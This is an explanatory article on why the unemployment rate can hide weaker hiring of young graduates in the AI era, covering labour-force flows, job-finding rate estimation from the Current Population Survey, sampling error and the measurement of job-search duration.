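# Measuring AI's effect on early-career workers through job finding and hiring rather than unemployment rates

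## What an unemployment rate hides about hiring

Economists disagree about whether generative artificial intelligence (AI) is making it harder for young people to start a career, and US data are mixed. Layoffs are rare. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) gives a layoff and discharge rate of 1% for October 2026, near historic lows. Employment grew slowly, by about 74,000 jobs a month, over the year to October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*). More recent figures are weaker, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs in November and the bureau taking 78,000 off its earlier totals for September and October (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Despite the low layoff rate, recent graduates describe a hard market. One 21-year-old engineer in NPR's *Many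 recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) had sent about 450 applications in a year and had about 19 interviews and no offer.

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, code or images and produces new material of the same kind on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to the general public, in November 2022, and most studies of AI and jobs count from that month. The date is convenient but debatable, since employers came to rely on the software gradually. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no agreement on when use at work became widespread. Young workers are the natural group in which to look for an effect. Junior jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing, which AI can now largely do, according to *What is really happening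 to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

The usual figures on young graduates come from the New York Fed, the New York branch of the US central bank, which counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), an article on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. It had been about 5.7% at the end of 2025. Over a longer period the rate rose, from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. The rate for the whole labour force was 4.0% in November. Another 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree. The unemployment rate does not distinguish them from graduates who got the job they trained for.

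An unemployment rate of 5.2% means that about 95 in every 100 young graduates in the labour force have some kind of work. That is hard to reconcile with 450 applications, and the way the rate works is part of the explanation.

### Three states and six flows

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), whose interviewers contact about 60,000 US households every month. They ask what each person did in one particular week, usually the one containing the 12th, and never ask whether the person is unemployed. A computer then sorts the answers into three states, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines as follows.

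- Employed people did any work at all for pay or profit in that week, or had a job from which they were temporarily absent. One shift in a café is enough. So is 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business.
- Unemployed people had no job, had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks, and could have started. Sending an application or ringing an employer counts as looking; reading job advertisements does not. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count without looking.
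- Everyone else is outside the labour force, including most full-time students and people who want a job but have stopped searching.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people. It excludes people outside the labour force.

The engineer, for example, began applying while still a student. If she could not have started a job at once, the survey would have counted her as outside the labour force until she graduated in May, and so missed most of her search. She would then have become unemployed without having lost a job. The bureau gives a similar example of a student who applies in April for work she cannot begin before mid-June.

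Counts like these are stocks: the number of people in a state at one moment. A flow is the number who move from one state to another over a period. Three states allow six such moves, and the bureau can estimate them because it interviews the same households for several months running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) gives these figures, in millions of people and adjusted for the season:

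| State in September 2026 | Employed in October | Unemployed in October | Outside the labour force in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (163.15) | 156.68 | 1.56 | 4.87 |
| Unemployed (7.11) | 1.87 | 3.68 | 1.56 |
| Outside the labour force (105.29) | 5.03 | 1.81 | 98.23 |

The job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who are in work a month later. In the table, that is 1.87 million out of 7.11 million, or 26%. The separation rate into unemployment is the share of employed people who are unemployed a month later, which is just under 1% in the table.

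The number of unemployed people fell by only 41,000 between the two months, but about 3.4 million people entered unemployment and about 3.4 million left it. Of those who left, 46% dropped out of the labour force rather than moving into a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these flows partly because a fall in unemployment can mean that people found work or that they gave up. In November 2026, the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% while employers were cutting jobs. Rainey reports that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people.

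The table also shows that 5.03 million people enter work from outside the labour force (direct entry), compared with 1.87 million from unemployment. A student who lines up a job before graduating and starts it in June enters this way and is never counted as unemployed.

### Losing a job and never getting one

Arguments about AI and displacement often treat two different events as one. An employer may dismiss someone whose work the software can now do, or it may not fill a post it would otherwise have filled, so the person who would have been hired keeps looking for work. A dismissal leaves traces, such as a date, a former employer and perhaps a claim for benefits, but an unfilled post leaves almost none because nobody knows who would have been hired.

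An employer that wants fewer people has good reason to cut hiring rather than lay people off. In October, 2.1% of workers quit their jobs, twice the rate of layoffs, according to Irwin. A firm that lost people at that pace and replaced nobody would shrink by more than a fifth in a year without dismissing anyone. Fairlie and Wu say that firms may respond to new technology in general by cutting hiring before they lay off existing workers. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, though executives' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence of how many jobs have disappeared.

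Dismissal is the larger danger for someone ten years into a job, while a graduate looking for a first job depends entirely on hiring. When employers cut back on both, people with jobs become more secure and people without them take longer to find work. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, attributes much of the weak market for young graduates to a depressed hiring rate. Because the slowdown appears across industries, the report identifies the cause as a general low-hire, low-fire market, in which employers hire few people and workers keep their jobs, rather than AI.

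### Why the rate can stand still while search gets longer

A little algebra shows how a fall in hiring can fail to move the unemployment rate. Suppose for the moment that everyone in the labour force is either employed or unemployed. Let *u* be the unemployment rate, *s* the monthly separation rate into unemployment and *f* the job-finding rate. Each month a share *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force loses work and a share *fu* finds it. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal:

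*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, and therefore *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

This is the steady-state rate. The actual unemployment rate approaches it quickly, because each month the gap between them shrinks to 1 − *s* − *f* of its previous size. With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, only about a sixth of the gap is left after six months. If an unemployed person has the same chance *f* of finding work every month, the average search lasts 1/*f* months.

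In the table below, separations and job finding both fall by a fifth in the second row, while only job finding falls in the third.

| Separation rate *s* | Job-finding rate *f* | Unemployment rate *u* | Average search | Still searching after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 25% | 3.85% | 4 months | 18% |
| 0.8% | 20% | 3.85% | 5 months | 26% |
| 1.0% | 20% | 4.76% | 5 months | 26% |

The job market is considerably worse for job seekers in the second row than in the first. Search takes a month longer on average, and in a labour force of 100,000, 769 unemployed people find work each month instead of 962. Yet the unemployment rate is 3.85% in both rows, and it would not have changed even for a month during the transition, because it depends only on the ratio of the separation rate *s* to the job-finding rate *f*, which is 0.04 in both. The third row shows that the unemployment rate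 rises when hiring falls only if separations do not fall too.

Real figures do not fit the formula exactly. The October rates of 0.96% and 26.2% imply unemployment of 3.5%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. Most of the difference comes from the third state. Someone who leaves a job, spends some months outside the labour force and then starts looking has reached unemployment by a detour, which *s* leaves out. To put the detours back, let *a* be the monthly rate at which employed people leave the labour force (3.0% in October), *b* the rate at which unemployed people leave it (21.9%), and *p* the share of people entering the labour force who enter as unemployed (26%). The balance then becomes

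*u* / (1 − *u*) = (*s* + *pa*) / (*f* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

which gives 4.0% for October. The cancelling happens here too. If all the rates out of employment and out of unemployment fall by a fifth, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together and *u* stays where it was.

Fewer job losses can offset weaker hiring in the unemployment rate only when many people already have jobs. Few people who finished a degree last month do, so a fall in hiring should raise their unemployment rate fairly directly. The New York Fed's age range, 22 to 27, mixes them with graduates who have been working for years. Fairlie and Wu come closer to isolating new graduates. They study graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education, and look at June, July and August, when the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. In the summer of 2026 they found no spike compared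 with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because they compare 2026 with the previous four summers, three of which came after the release of ChatGPT.

### Leaving the count

The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work and are no longer counted. If 940 of 1,000 graduates are working and the other 60 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 6.0%. If 20 of those 60 then stop looking because they give up or return to university, the rate falls to 40 out of 980, or 4.1%. Nobody has found a job, and the share of the 1,000 who are working is still 94%.

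Fairlie and Wu tried to measure the first sort of leaver. They added to the unemployed those graduates who told the survey that they wanted a job but were not searching for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, which is a lot when the official rate is around 5%. Even on the wider measure, they found no statistically significant increase in the summer of 2026. However, their sample leaves out anyone still enrolled, so neither measure would show it if more graduates than usual started a master's degree because they could not find work.

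People leaving the labour force also distort a prominent comparison in the debate, between the unemployment rates of young graduates and young people without degrees. The gap between the two rates has narrowed, which some commentators take as a sign that AI is reducing graduate work. But according to Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, the participation rate (the share of people working or looking for work) fell by 2.6 percentage points among young people without degrees between 2006 and 2025, and by only 0.8 points among young graduates. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found the same pattern over a single year among 22- to 25-year-olds: those without degrees had disproportionately stopped looking for work, while graduates were participating at about the same rate as in mid-2023. When unemployed people without degrees stop looking,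 their group's unemployment rate falls and the gap narrows, even if employers hire just as many graduates as before.

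## Estimating the job-finding rate from a household survey

The Current Population Survey has no question about how long anyone took to find a job. Economists estimate job-finding rates, such as the 26% for October 2026, by comparing answers about the same people in two successive months or by inferring from published totals how many people left unemployment. Both methods work well enough for the whole labour force. But unemployed graduates in their early twenties are a much smaller group and move house more often, and several ordinary features of the survey can make a change in their job-finding rate look larger, smaller or later than it was.

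### Matching people across months

The Census Bureau conducts the interviews for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and samples addresses rather than named people. According to *Current Population Survey*, a chapter of the BLS methods handbook, the sample consists of eight rotation groups, each representative of the country. Each group stays in the sample for four consecutive months, leaves for eight, and returns for a final four. An address that entered in January 2026 was due for interviews from January to April 2026 and is due again from January to April 2027.

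One group starts each month, so in any month all but two of the eight groups, those having their fourth and eighth interviews, are due for another interview the next month. Three quarters of the sample therefore overlaps from one month to the next, and researchers can link those records person by person, either by comparing household identifiers, sex, race and age or by using a ready-made number. *Linking and the CPS*, from the data project IPUMS, describes one such number, which IPUMS attaches to a person every time he or she appears in the survey.

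The job-finding rate for October is the share of people unemployed in September who had a job in October. The calculation includes only people whose September and October records can be linked, and weights each person by the number of people he or she represents.

One adult usually answers for the whole household. A parent may therefore be describing the job search of a 23-year-old who lives at home. Since late 2017 the sample has excluded college dormitories, so the survey reaches students who live in them only through their parents' addresses.

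### Shimer's method, which needs only published counts

Matched files take work to build. Shimer (2007), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, gave an alternative that uses three numbers BLS publishes every month: unemployment in one month, *U*(*t*); unemployment in the next, *U*(*t*+1); and the number in that second month who have been unemployed for less than five weeks, *N*(*t*+1). Everyone unemployed in the second month either was already unemployed in the first or has become unemployed since. If *F* is the share of the first month's unemployed who leave, then

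*U*(*t*+1) = (1 − *F*) × *U*(*t*) + *N*(*t*+1), and therefore *F* = 1 − (*U*(*t*+1) − *N*(*t*+1)) / *U*(*t*).

Suppose that 1,000 people are unemployed in one month and 1,020 in the next, and that 300 of the 1,020 are newly unemployed. The other 720 must be from the original 1,000, so 280 people have left unemployment and *F* is 28%.

Shimer then converts *F* into a continuous rate, *f* = −ln(1 − *F*), which here is 0.33 a month. (In the steady-state formula, *f* stood for the monthly share, which is *F* here.) The continuous rate is higher than 28% because the pool of people still looking shrinks during the month. It is useful because the interval between interviews varies. In late 2025, according to Rodgers's IPUMS article *A Missing Piece*, the survey's reference weeks for September and October began five weeks apart, and those for November and December began four weeks apart. At the same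 rate of 0.33 a month, 31% of unemployed people leave unemployment in five weeks and 26% in four.

Shimer used this method to trace the job-finding rate back to 1948, and found that changes in it accounted for about three quarters of the fluctuations in US unemployment. The method assumes that nobody enters or leaves the labour force, which is a poor assumption for young graduates. It counts all 280 people who left unemployment in the example as job finders, including those who gave up looking. If 46% of them had left the labour force, as in October 2026, only about 150 would have found work, and the job-finding rate would be 15%.

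Shimer checked *F* against the rate from matched records and found it consistently higher, by about 32 log points, or nearly 40%, which he thought was probably due to exits from the labour force. The two series had a correlation of 0.94, so the difference hardly matters for tracing booms and recessions. It matters a good deal when job finding and labour force exits move in opposite directions. If the number finding work fell from 150 to 120 while the number leaving the labour force rose from 130 to 160, *F* would stay at 28%. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in the Richmond Fed brief *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, report that since 2023 unemployed people have become less likely both to find work and to leave the labour force. Part of any fall in *F* since then therefore comes from people who kept looking when they would once have stopped.

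New graduates can also make the estimate too low, because the survey measures how long people have been searching, and a search can begin before unemployment does. Someone who starts applying in January as a student and first counts as unemployed in June reports five months of search, so the formula treats her as if she had already been unemployed in May. If 20 of the 720 in the example were graduates like her, only 700 of the original 1,000 would remain, and the true share leaving unemployment would be 30% rather than 28%. In early summer, when many graduates start to count as unemployed, the formula can even produce a negative rate for new graduates.

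The count of newly unemployed people also changed in 1994. Until then, interviewers asked everyone who was unemployed how long they had been looking. Now they ask once, and if the person is still unemployed a month later, a computer adds four or five weeks to the earlier answer. Someone who worked for two weeks between interviews and then lost the job used to count as newly unemployed but no longer does. Shimer found that the newly unemployed made up 41.6% of all unemployed people before the change and 37.9% after it. Among people in their first or fifth interview, whom interviewers still ask directly, the share was 44.2% after the change. He therefore used those two groups from 1994 on, and found that multiplying the published count by 1.1 gave very similar results. In the example, this adjustment raises the count from 300 to 330 and *F* from 28% to 31%.

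### What two interviews a month apart miss

Matched records separate people who found work from people who stopped looking, but they also contain errors. One source of error is time aggregation, which occurs because the survey observes people once a month and misses changes in between. An unemployed graduate who starts a job a week after one survey interview and loses it a week before the next appears to have been unemployed throughout.

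Shimer argues that missing people who find and lose a job between monthly interviews has little effect on the estimated job-finding rate, because few people lose a job in the month they find it. His two-state equations support this. If unemployed people find work at a continuous rate of 0.33 a month and employed people lose it at 0.04, which is high, the survey records 27.6% of unemployed people as moving into work, compared with the 28.1% who find a job during the month.

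The separation rate is more biased, because someone who loses a job and finds another before the next survey is never recorded as unemployed. When job finding slows, fewer people manage this, so recorded separations rise even if employers dismiss no more people than before. If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs every month, the survey records 1.27% as moving into unemployment when *F* is 28% and 1.34% when *F* is 20%. Shimer corrects for this by searching numerically for the six continuous-time transition rates between the three states that would together produce the six flows in the matched data.

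Misrecorded status is harder to correct. A respondent may forget a few hours of paid work, or count reading job advertisements as looking for a job. Such mistakes partly cancel in stocks but add up in flows, because one wrong answer creates a false move into the wrong state and another back out of it. About 105 million people were outside the labour force in September 2026. If interviewers had wrongly recorded one in 200 of them as unemployed, then recorded them correctly in October, they would have created about 530,000 false exits from unemployment, compared with the 1.56 million exits to outside the labour force recorded that month.

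Misclassifying people as unemployed can bias the estimated job-finding rate in either direction. A student wrongly recorded as unemployed is unlikely to be working a month later, which lowers the rate. An employee wrongly recorded as unemployed will seem to have found a job by the next interview, which raises it.

Abowd and Zellner (1985) and Poterba and Summers (1986) estimated how often such mistakes occur using reinterviews, in which the Census Bureau checked some households' earlier answers. Both found that uncorrected data greatly exaggerate movement between states, above all between unemployment and being outside the labour force. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2015) also tried a simpler rule. If a person is outside the labour force for a single month between two months of unemployment, the rule counts all three months as unemployment. It likewise counts a single month of unemployment between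 two months outside the labour force as time outside the labour force.

Neither correction suits young graduates especially well. The first relies on reinterviews from around 1980 that cover the whole population. The second removes real pauses in job search, such as when a graduate sends no applications in December and starts again in January.

People who move house are a particular problem at this age because the survey samples addresses and, as Rodgers notes, interviewers do not follow anyone to a new home. Suppose that 25 of 100 unemployed graduates find work, and that eight of the 25 move to another city for the job, while six of the other 75 also move. The matched file then contains 17 job finders among 86 people, a rate of 20% instead of 25%. Statisticians can reweight the remaining people to resemble the original group in age or sex, but they do not know which of the missing people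 had found work. If fewer graduates move for jobs when hiring is weak, this bias shrinks as the true rate falls, so the recorded fall is too small.

Households also refuse to take part more often than they used to. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) puts the response rate in the upper 60s, down from the low 90s 15 years earlier. The sample is still 60,000 households, as it was in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) lists falling response rates among the risks to data quality. Nonresponse removes more data from job-finding estimates than from the unemployment rate, because matching a person across two months requires a response in both.

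### The missing October and later changes to the survey

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Interviewers did not collect household data for October during the shutdown or afterward, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. Rodgers describes this as the only gap in the public monthly files since January 1976. Without the October data, researchers cannot match respondents from September to October 2025 or from October to November. Shimer's formula also fails for these intervals because it requires an unemployment count at both ends.

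The October interviews did not take place, but the rotation of addresses continued on schedule, so half of the September sample was due for interview in November. Researchers can link those people's September and November responses, but this gives a two-month job-finding rate. A steady monthly rate of 25% would appear as about 44%, excluding anyone who found a job and lost it between the two interviews.

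The November 2025 data are also weaker than usual. The response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous twelve months. Because there were no October answers to update, interviewers had to ask every job seeker how long they had been looking, much as they did before 1994. November's count of newly unemployed people is therefore probably too high to compare with the months on either side.

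Changes to the sample have done less damage. BLS brought in new addresses based on the 2020 census, one rotation group a month, between April 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a negligible effect on published estimates (*Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*), and replacing addresses gradually leaves most month-to-month matches intact. The head of BLS said in June 2024 that the sample would shrink to 55,000 households starting in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints*, 2024), but the cut seems not to have lasted, since BLS still gave the figure as 60,000 in April 2026.

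The two agencies also want to make a larger change, which is to let households answer online. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the years for phasing in changes. BLS wants to run the online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months first, since people may answer questions about job search differently on a screen than to an interviewer. Without that overlap, nobody could tell how much of a change in measured unemployment was real and how much came from the new questionnaire.

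### Ninety job seekers a month

Even without these errors, the survey includes few unemployed graduates. A group of eight million workers with the 5.2% unemployment rate of recent graduates would contain 416,000 unemployed people. If each respondent represents 3,500 people, about 120 of them would be in the sample, and about 90 of those would be due for another interview the following month.

If the true job-finding rate is 25%, the standard error of an estimate from 90 people (the typical size of its chance error) is

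√(0.25 × 0.75 / 90) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

About nine times out of ten, an estimate falls within 1.645 standard errors of the true value, which here means between about 17% and 33%. Changes between two months are harder to detect because both estimates contain chance error. The rate would have to move by nearly 11 points to pass the usual 90% test, so a fall from 25% to 20% in one month would not.

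The usual remedy is to pool twelve months of data. This gives 1,080 observations and lowers the standard error to about 1.3 points, enough to detect a difference of roughly three points between one year and the next. A fall from 25% to 20% would show up clearly, but a fall from 25% to 23% would not. These figures are best cases, because the survey samples addresses in clusters and weights people unequally, both of which usually add to the error, and some of the 90 people in each month's sample will have moved or will not answer the second time.

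Pooling also removes the seasonal pattern, which is strong for a group that enters the labour market every summer, but it blurs the timing of any change. A twelve-month average ending in October 2026 is centred on the spring of that year. If the job-finding rate dropped by five points overnight, the average would fall by 0.4 points in the first month, by 2.5 points after six months, and by the full five only after a year. Economists studying AI often try to tell whether hiring turned down before or after the release of ChatGPT, and the average makes this harder. Anyone who dates a sudden drop by the average's low point will put it twelve months too late.

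Because of the shutdown, a one-year pool that includes both lost intervals has only ten months of matches, which raises the standard error to about 1.4 points and under-represents the autumn. The first complete one-year pool after the gap runs from the November-to-December match of 2025 to the October-to-November match of 2026.

### Holding the mix of job seekers fixed

A change in the job-finding rate that is too large to be due to chance may still reflect only a change in who is unemployed, because some kinds of job seekers find work faster than others. Between 1976 and 2007, by Shimer's measure, 31.7% of people who had lost a job and were not waiting for recall left unemployment in an average month, compared with 48.2% of other unemployed people. If the first group grew from 40% to 60% of the unemployed, the overall rate would fall from 41.6% to 38.3% even if neither group's rate changed.

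Economists disagree about how much differences among job seekers matter. *Measuring Job-Finding Rates and Matching Efficiency with Heterogeneous Job-Seekers* (Hall and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2018) examines how well the labour market matches job seekers with vacancies. Measures that treated all unemployed people alike, and ignored job seekers who were not unemployed, suggested a 28% drop in this efficiency. After allowing for different kinds of job seeker, the paper finds a smooth decline from 2001 to 2013. Shimer had earlier split the unemployed by age, sex, race, marital status, region, education and reason for unemployment, and concluded that changes in the mix explained little of the change in the job-finding rate. Changes in the mix by reason for unemployment, which mattered most, moved the rate only from 41.2% in 1992 to 43.5% in 2000, while changes in the rates within each group moved it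 from 36.5% to 50.0%.

Shimer's result is reassuring for the whole labour force over the business cycle, but less so for a few hundred thousand young graduates over three or four years, when the mix of first-time job seekers and people who have lost a job can shift quickly.

To hold the mix of job seekers fixed, a researcher estimates the job-finding rate separately for each type, then averages the rates using the same shares in every period. In the example above, keeping the shares at 40% and 60% correctly gives 41.6% in both periods. Sample size again limits the method. Dividing 90 job seekers among four types leaves about 22 in each, so the estimated rate for any one type has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

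Age and degree are safe choices for defining types of job seekers, because slower hiring does not change them. Time spent searching is a poor choice because when employers cut hiring, more people become long-term job seekers, who find work more slowly. Holding their share fixed would remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

This method misses one shift in the mix of unemployed graduates. Students with the best prospects often go straight from their degree into a job (direct entry). If employers cut back on early offers, some of these students will become unemployed, and they may still find work faster than the others. The job-finding rate of unemployed graduates could then hold steady, or even rise, even though first jobs had become harder to get. Adjusting for age, sex and degree would not remove the effect, because the survey does not record which graduates would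 have had an offer in a better year.

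## How long job search lasts

Unemployed Americans in November 2026 had been looking for work for an average of 28.1 weeks and a median of 12.6 weeks, up from 23.7 and 10.0 weeks a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026). These figures cover only people who are still searching, not those who have already found work. They therefore don't show that a graduate who starts looking now will need about six and a half months to find a job, or that the search will take a month longer than it did last year.

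### Finished and unfinished searches

A spell is one unbroken period of job search, and it is completed when the search ends. The CPS asks people how long they have been looking so far, so the durations it records are all for spells still in progress, which statisticians call censored. If someone has been searching for 20 weeks, the full spell will last at least that long, but its final length is unknown.

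Researchers usually handle censoring by estimating the hazard, the chance that someone still searching at the start of a month finds work during it. The hazard in the fourth month is the number of people who find work that month divided by the number still searching when it begins. Someone whose record stops after six months counts in the first six calculations and in none after that.

Measures of how long job search lasts can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 people start looking for work every month. Half are quick finders, who have a 50% chance of getting a job each month, and half are slow finders, who have a 10% chance. These chances stay the same however long people search. The table follows the 1,000 people who start in one month.

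| Month of search | Still searching as the month begins | Quick finders among them | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 700 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 530 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | 427 | 15% | 16% |
| 7 | 274 | 3% | 11% |
| 12 | 157 | 0.2% | 10% |

Quick finders take two months on average and slow finders take ten, so the average completed spell lasts six months. The typical search is shorter, because more than half of the people who start looking have a job by the end of the third month.

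Job searches would look longer in a monthly survey. The pool of job seekers settles at 6,000, with 1,000 quick finders and 5,000 slow ones. Slow finders are half of all starters but five-sixths of the pool, because a ten-month spell is counted in ten surveys and a two-month spell in only two. If the first month of search counts as one, the quick finders in the pool have been looking for two months on average and the slow finders for ten. The average for the whole pool is 8.7 months, and by the time these people find work they will have searched for 16.3 months on average.

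Each month 1,000 of the 6,000 job seekers find a job, an exit rate of 16.7%. As long as the pool is stable, dividing one by this rate gives the correct average length of a completed spell, six months. But the rate is well below the 30% chance that someone who has just started searching will find a job in a given month.

Following people forward in time produces the opposite error if the researcher ignores censoring. After six months, 726 of the 1,000 starters have found work, and their searches lasted 2.3 months on average. That average understates the length of job search because it leaves out the 274 people who are still looking.

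### Why the chance of a job falls with time

In the table, the hazard falls from 30% to 10% even though no individual's chance of finding a job changes. People with a high chance tend to leave first, so those still searching are increasingly people whose chance was low from the start. Economists call this dynamic selection.

The same column of hazards could come from 1,000 identical people who all begin with a 30% chance and whose chances fall as they search, which is called true duration dependence. Their skills may go out of date, they may lose touch with people who could recommend them, or employers may take a long gap as a bad sign. Both explanations fit the data on a single spell equally well. If long search itself does harm, a year of weak hiring could hold back that year's graduates even after employers start hiring again, whereas if selection explains the decline, their chances would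 recover with the market.

Observing the same people through more than one spell can help tell the readings apart. Under pure selection, someone who was slow to find work the first time tends to be slow the second time. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2024), in *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, applied this idea to Austrian social security records and found a large role for selection. Borovičková (2023), in *Why Do Long-Term Unemployed Workers Struggle to Find New Jobs?*, also using Austrian records, concludes that differences between workers matter more than time spent searching, especially in the first six months, when job finding falls most steeply.

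There is also direct evidence that employers hold long searches against applicants. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to real job openings in 100 US cities, varying at random how long the applicant had been out of work. Callbacks fell as the gap lengthened, mostly within the first eight months. In *Long-Term Unemployment and the Great Recession*, Kroft, Lange, Notowidigdo and Katz (2016) studied the surge in long-term unemployment after 2008. Changes in the age, occupation, industry and region of the unemployed explained very little of the surge. A model in which people become less likely to find a job the longer they are unemployed, and in which they move in and out of the labour force, explained most of it.

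The Austrian and American results conflict less than they seem to, because Kroft and colleagues ruled out only changes in characteristics that surveys record, while the Austrian studies attribute the decline to lasting differences that surveys mostly miss. A callback is also only one step towards a job, and a candidate who gets fewer may send more applications.

### Giving up as another way out

Some spells of job search end because the person stops looking. Statisticians treat this as a competing exit. Each month a job seeker may find work, leave the labour force, or keep looking, and each of the first two outcomes has its own hazard.

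Suppose that 25% of job seekers find work each month and 20% leave the labour force, which is close to the rates for October 2026. Then 45% stop searching each month, so the average search lasts 2.2 months and 56% of searches end in a job. If the share leaving falls to 15% and the share finding work stays the same, the average search lasts 2.5 months because people are more persistent, and 63% of searches end in a job.

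A researcher could treat graduates who stop searching before finding a job as censored and estimate how long they would have needed to find one. That assumes they would have done as well as the people who kept looking. Graduates who give up probably had worse prospects, so the estimate would be too short, although those who leave for a funded doctorate may have had better prospects.

### The rise in long-term unemployment

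US statistics count people as long-term unemployed once they have searched for work for 27 weeks. Their share of the unemployed rose from 21.1% in January 2025 to 26.0% that December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks* (2026). The share began rising in July 2022, without a recession.

Unemployment may have risen because more people entered it or because people left it more slowly. Borovičková and Macaluso separated the two using matched CPS records in the first of three Richmond Fed briefs, published in August 2026. Slower exits account for almost all of the rise, and most of the slowdown in exits comes from slower job finding. The flow from employment into unemployment stayed low, without layoffs on the scale of 2008–09 or 2020. Somewhat more people than usual entered unemployment from outside the labour force, but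 too few to be the main cause.

Exits from unemployment slowed most for people who had searched for 27 weeks or more. People in their first five weeks of searching found work nearly as often as before. The gap between the two groups has widened in past recessions, but Borovičková and Macaluso found no earlier case of it widening outside a recession.

The two-type example helps show why this is odd. If every job seeker's monthly chance of finding work fell by a fifth, to 40% for quick finders and 8% for slow ones, the hazard would drop from 30% to 24% in the first month but only from 11.1% to 10.3% in the seventh, because more quick finders would still be searching by then. A general slowdown would therefore narrow the gap between the early and late hazards. For the gap to widen, something must have hurt slow finders in particular or made long search itself more damaging.

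The brief pools unemployed people of all ages, so it cannot show that young people drove the change. In the Richmond Fed podcast interview *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), Macaluso says that people entering the labour market usually take somewhat longer to find work, especially when the market is weak, because they have little job-specific experience. The later briefs in the series look at AI exposure.

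The figures for 2026 need a different explanation. The long-term share reached 28.0% in November, the highest since December 2021, while the unemployment rate was falling. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the high share is now a sign of improvement. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of people who had searched for less than 15 weeks fell by about 940,000, while the number who had searched for longer fell by only 13,000. With fewer recent job seekers, the people still unemployed have been searching for longer on average.

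The example supports Berger's point. Initially, 45% of the pool are in their seventh month of search or later. If the number of people starting a search drops by a fifth for three months, the pool shrinks from 6,000 to about 5,550 and the long-term share rises to 48%, even though everyone's chance of finding work is unchanged. The people who were long-term unemployed in November had started looking by about May, so a fall in new job seekers over the summer could not yet have reduced their number.

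The government shutdown also explains part of the change. It probably inflated the count of new spells in November 2025, which lowered that month's median, so the true rise is probably smaller than the measured one from 10.0 to 12.6 weeks. None of this contradicts the Richmond Fed finding, which concerns the slowdown in exits since 2023.

### From the degree to the first job

Researchers can measure graduates' job searches from the date of graduation. A graduating class includes people who find work quickly as well as those who take longer, so the sample isn't biased towards long searches. The starting point is still somewhat arbitrary. A student who applied for jobs for eight months and started work the week after graduation has an eight-month search if it is measured from the first application, but a one-week search if it is measured from graduation.

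Researchers have three main sources for this.

- **Household surveys.** Comparing young graduates each summer approximates following a class, but the CPS does not record the month of a degree and interviews an address for only four months in a row.
- **First-destination surveys.** US universities ask their graduates what they are doing, usually within about six months of the degree, following standards set by the National Association of Colleges and Employers.
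- **Linked records.** The Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes programme matches transcripts from participating universities with the earnings that employers report, and publishes earnings one, five and ten years after the degree.

A six-month survey measures how many graduates have found work by then but gives little information about when they found it. In the two-type example, 73% would have a job at six months. If everyone's chance of finding a job each month fell by a fifth, the average search would grow from 6 to 7.5 months and the six-month figure would drop to 67%. The one-year figure would drop less, from 86% to 82%. Later measurements are therefore less sensitive to longer searches, and annual earnings are a poor way to detect them.

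Survey nonresponse can also inflate the measured employment rate. If 70% of graduates with jobs answer the survey but only 50% of those without jobs do, a true rate of 73% will appear to be 79%. If a university tries harder to reach its graduates one year, its measured rate may fall even if the true rate hasn't changed, because more graduates without jobs respond.

Linked records avoid this problem, because employers report earnings whether or not the graduate answers a questionnaire. The underlying records are quarterly, so a researcher with access to them can date a first job to within three months. However, they don't show whether a graduate without earnings is applying for jobs, studying, travelling, or working in another country.

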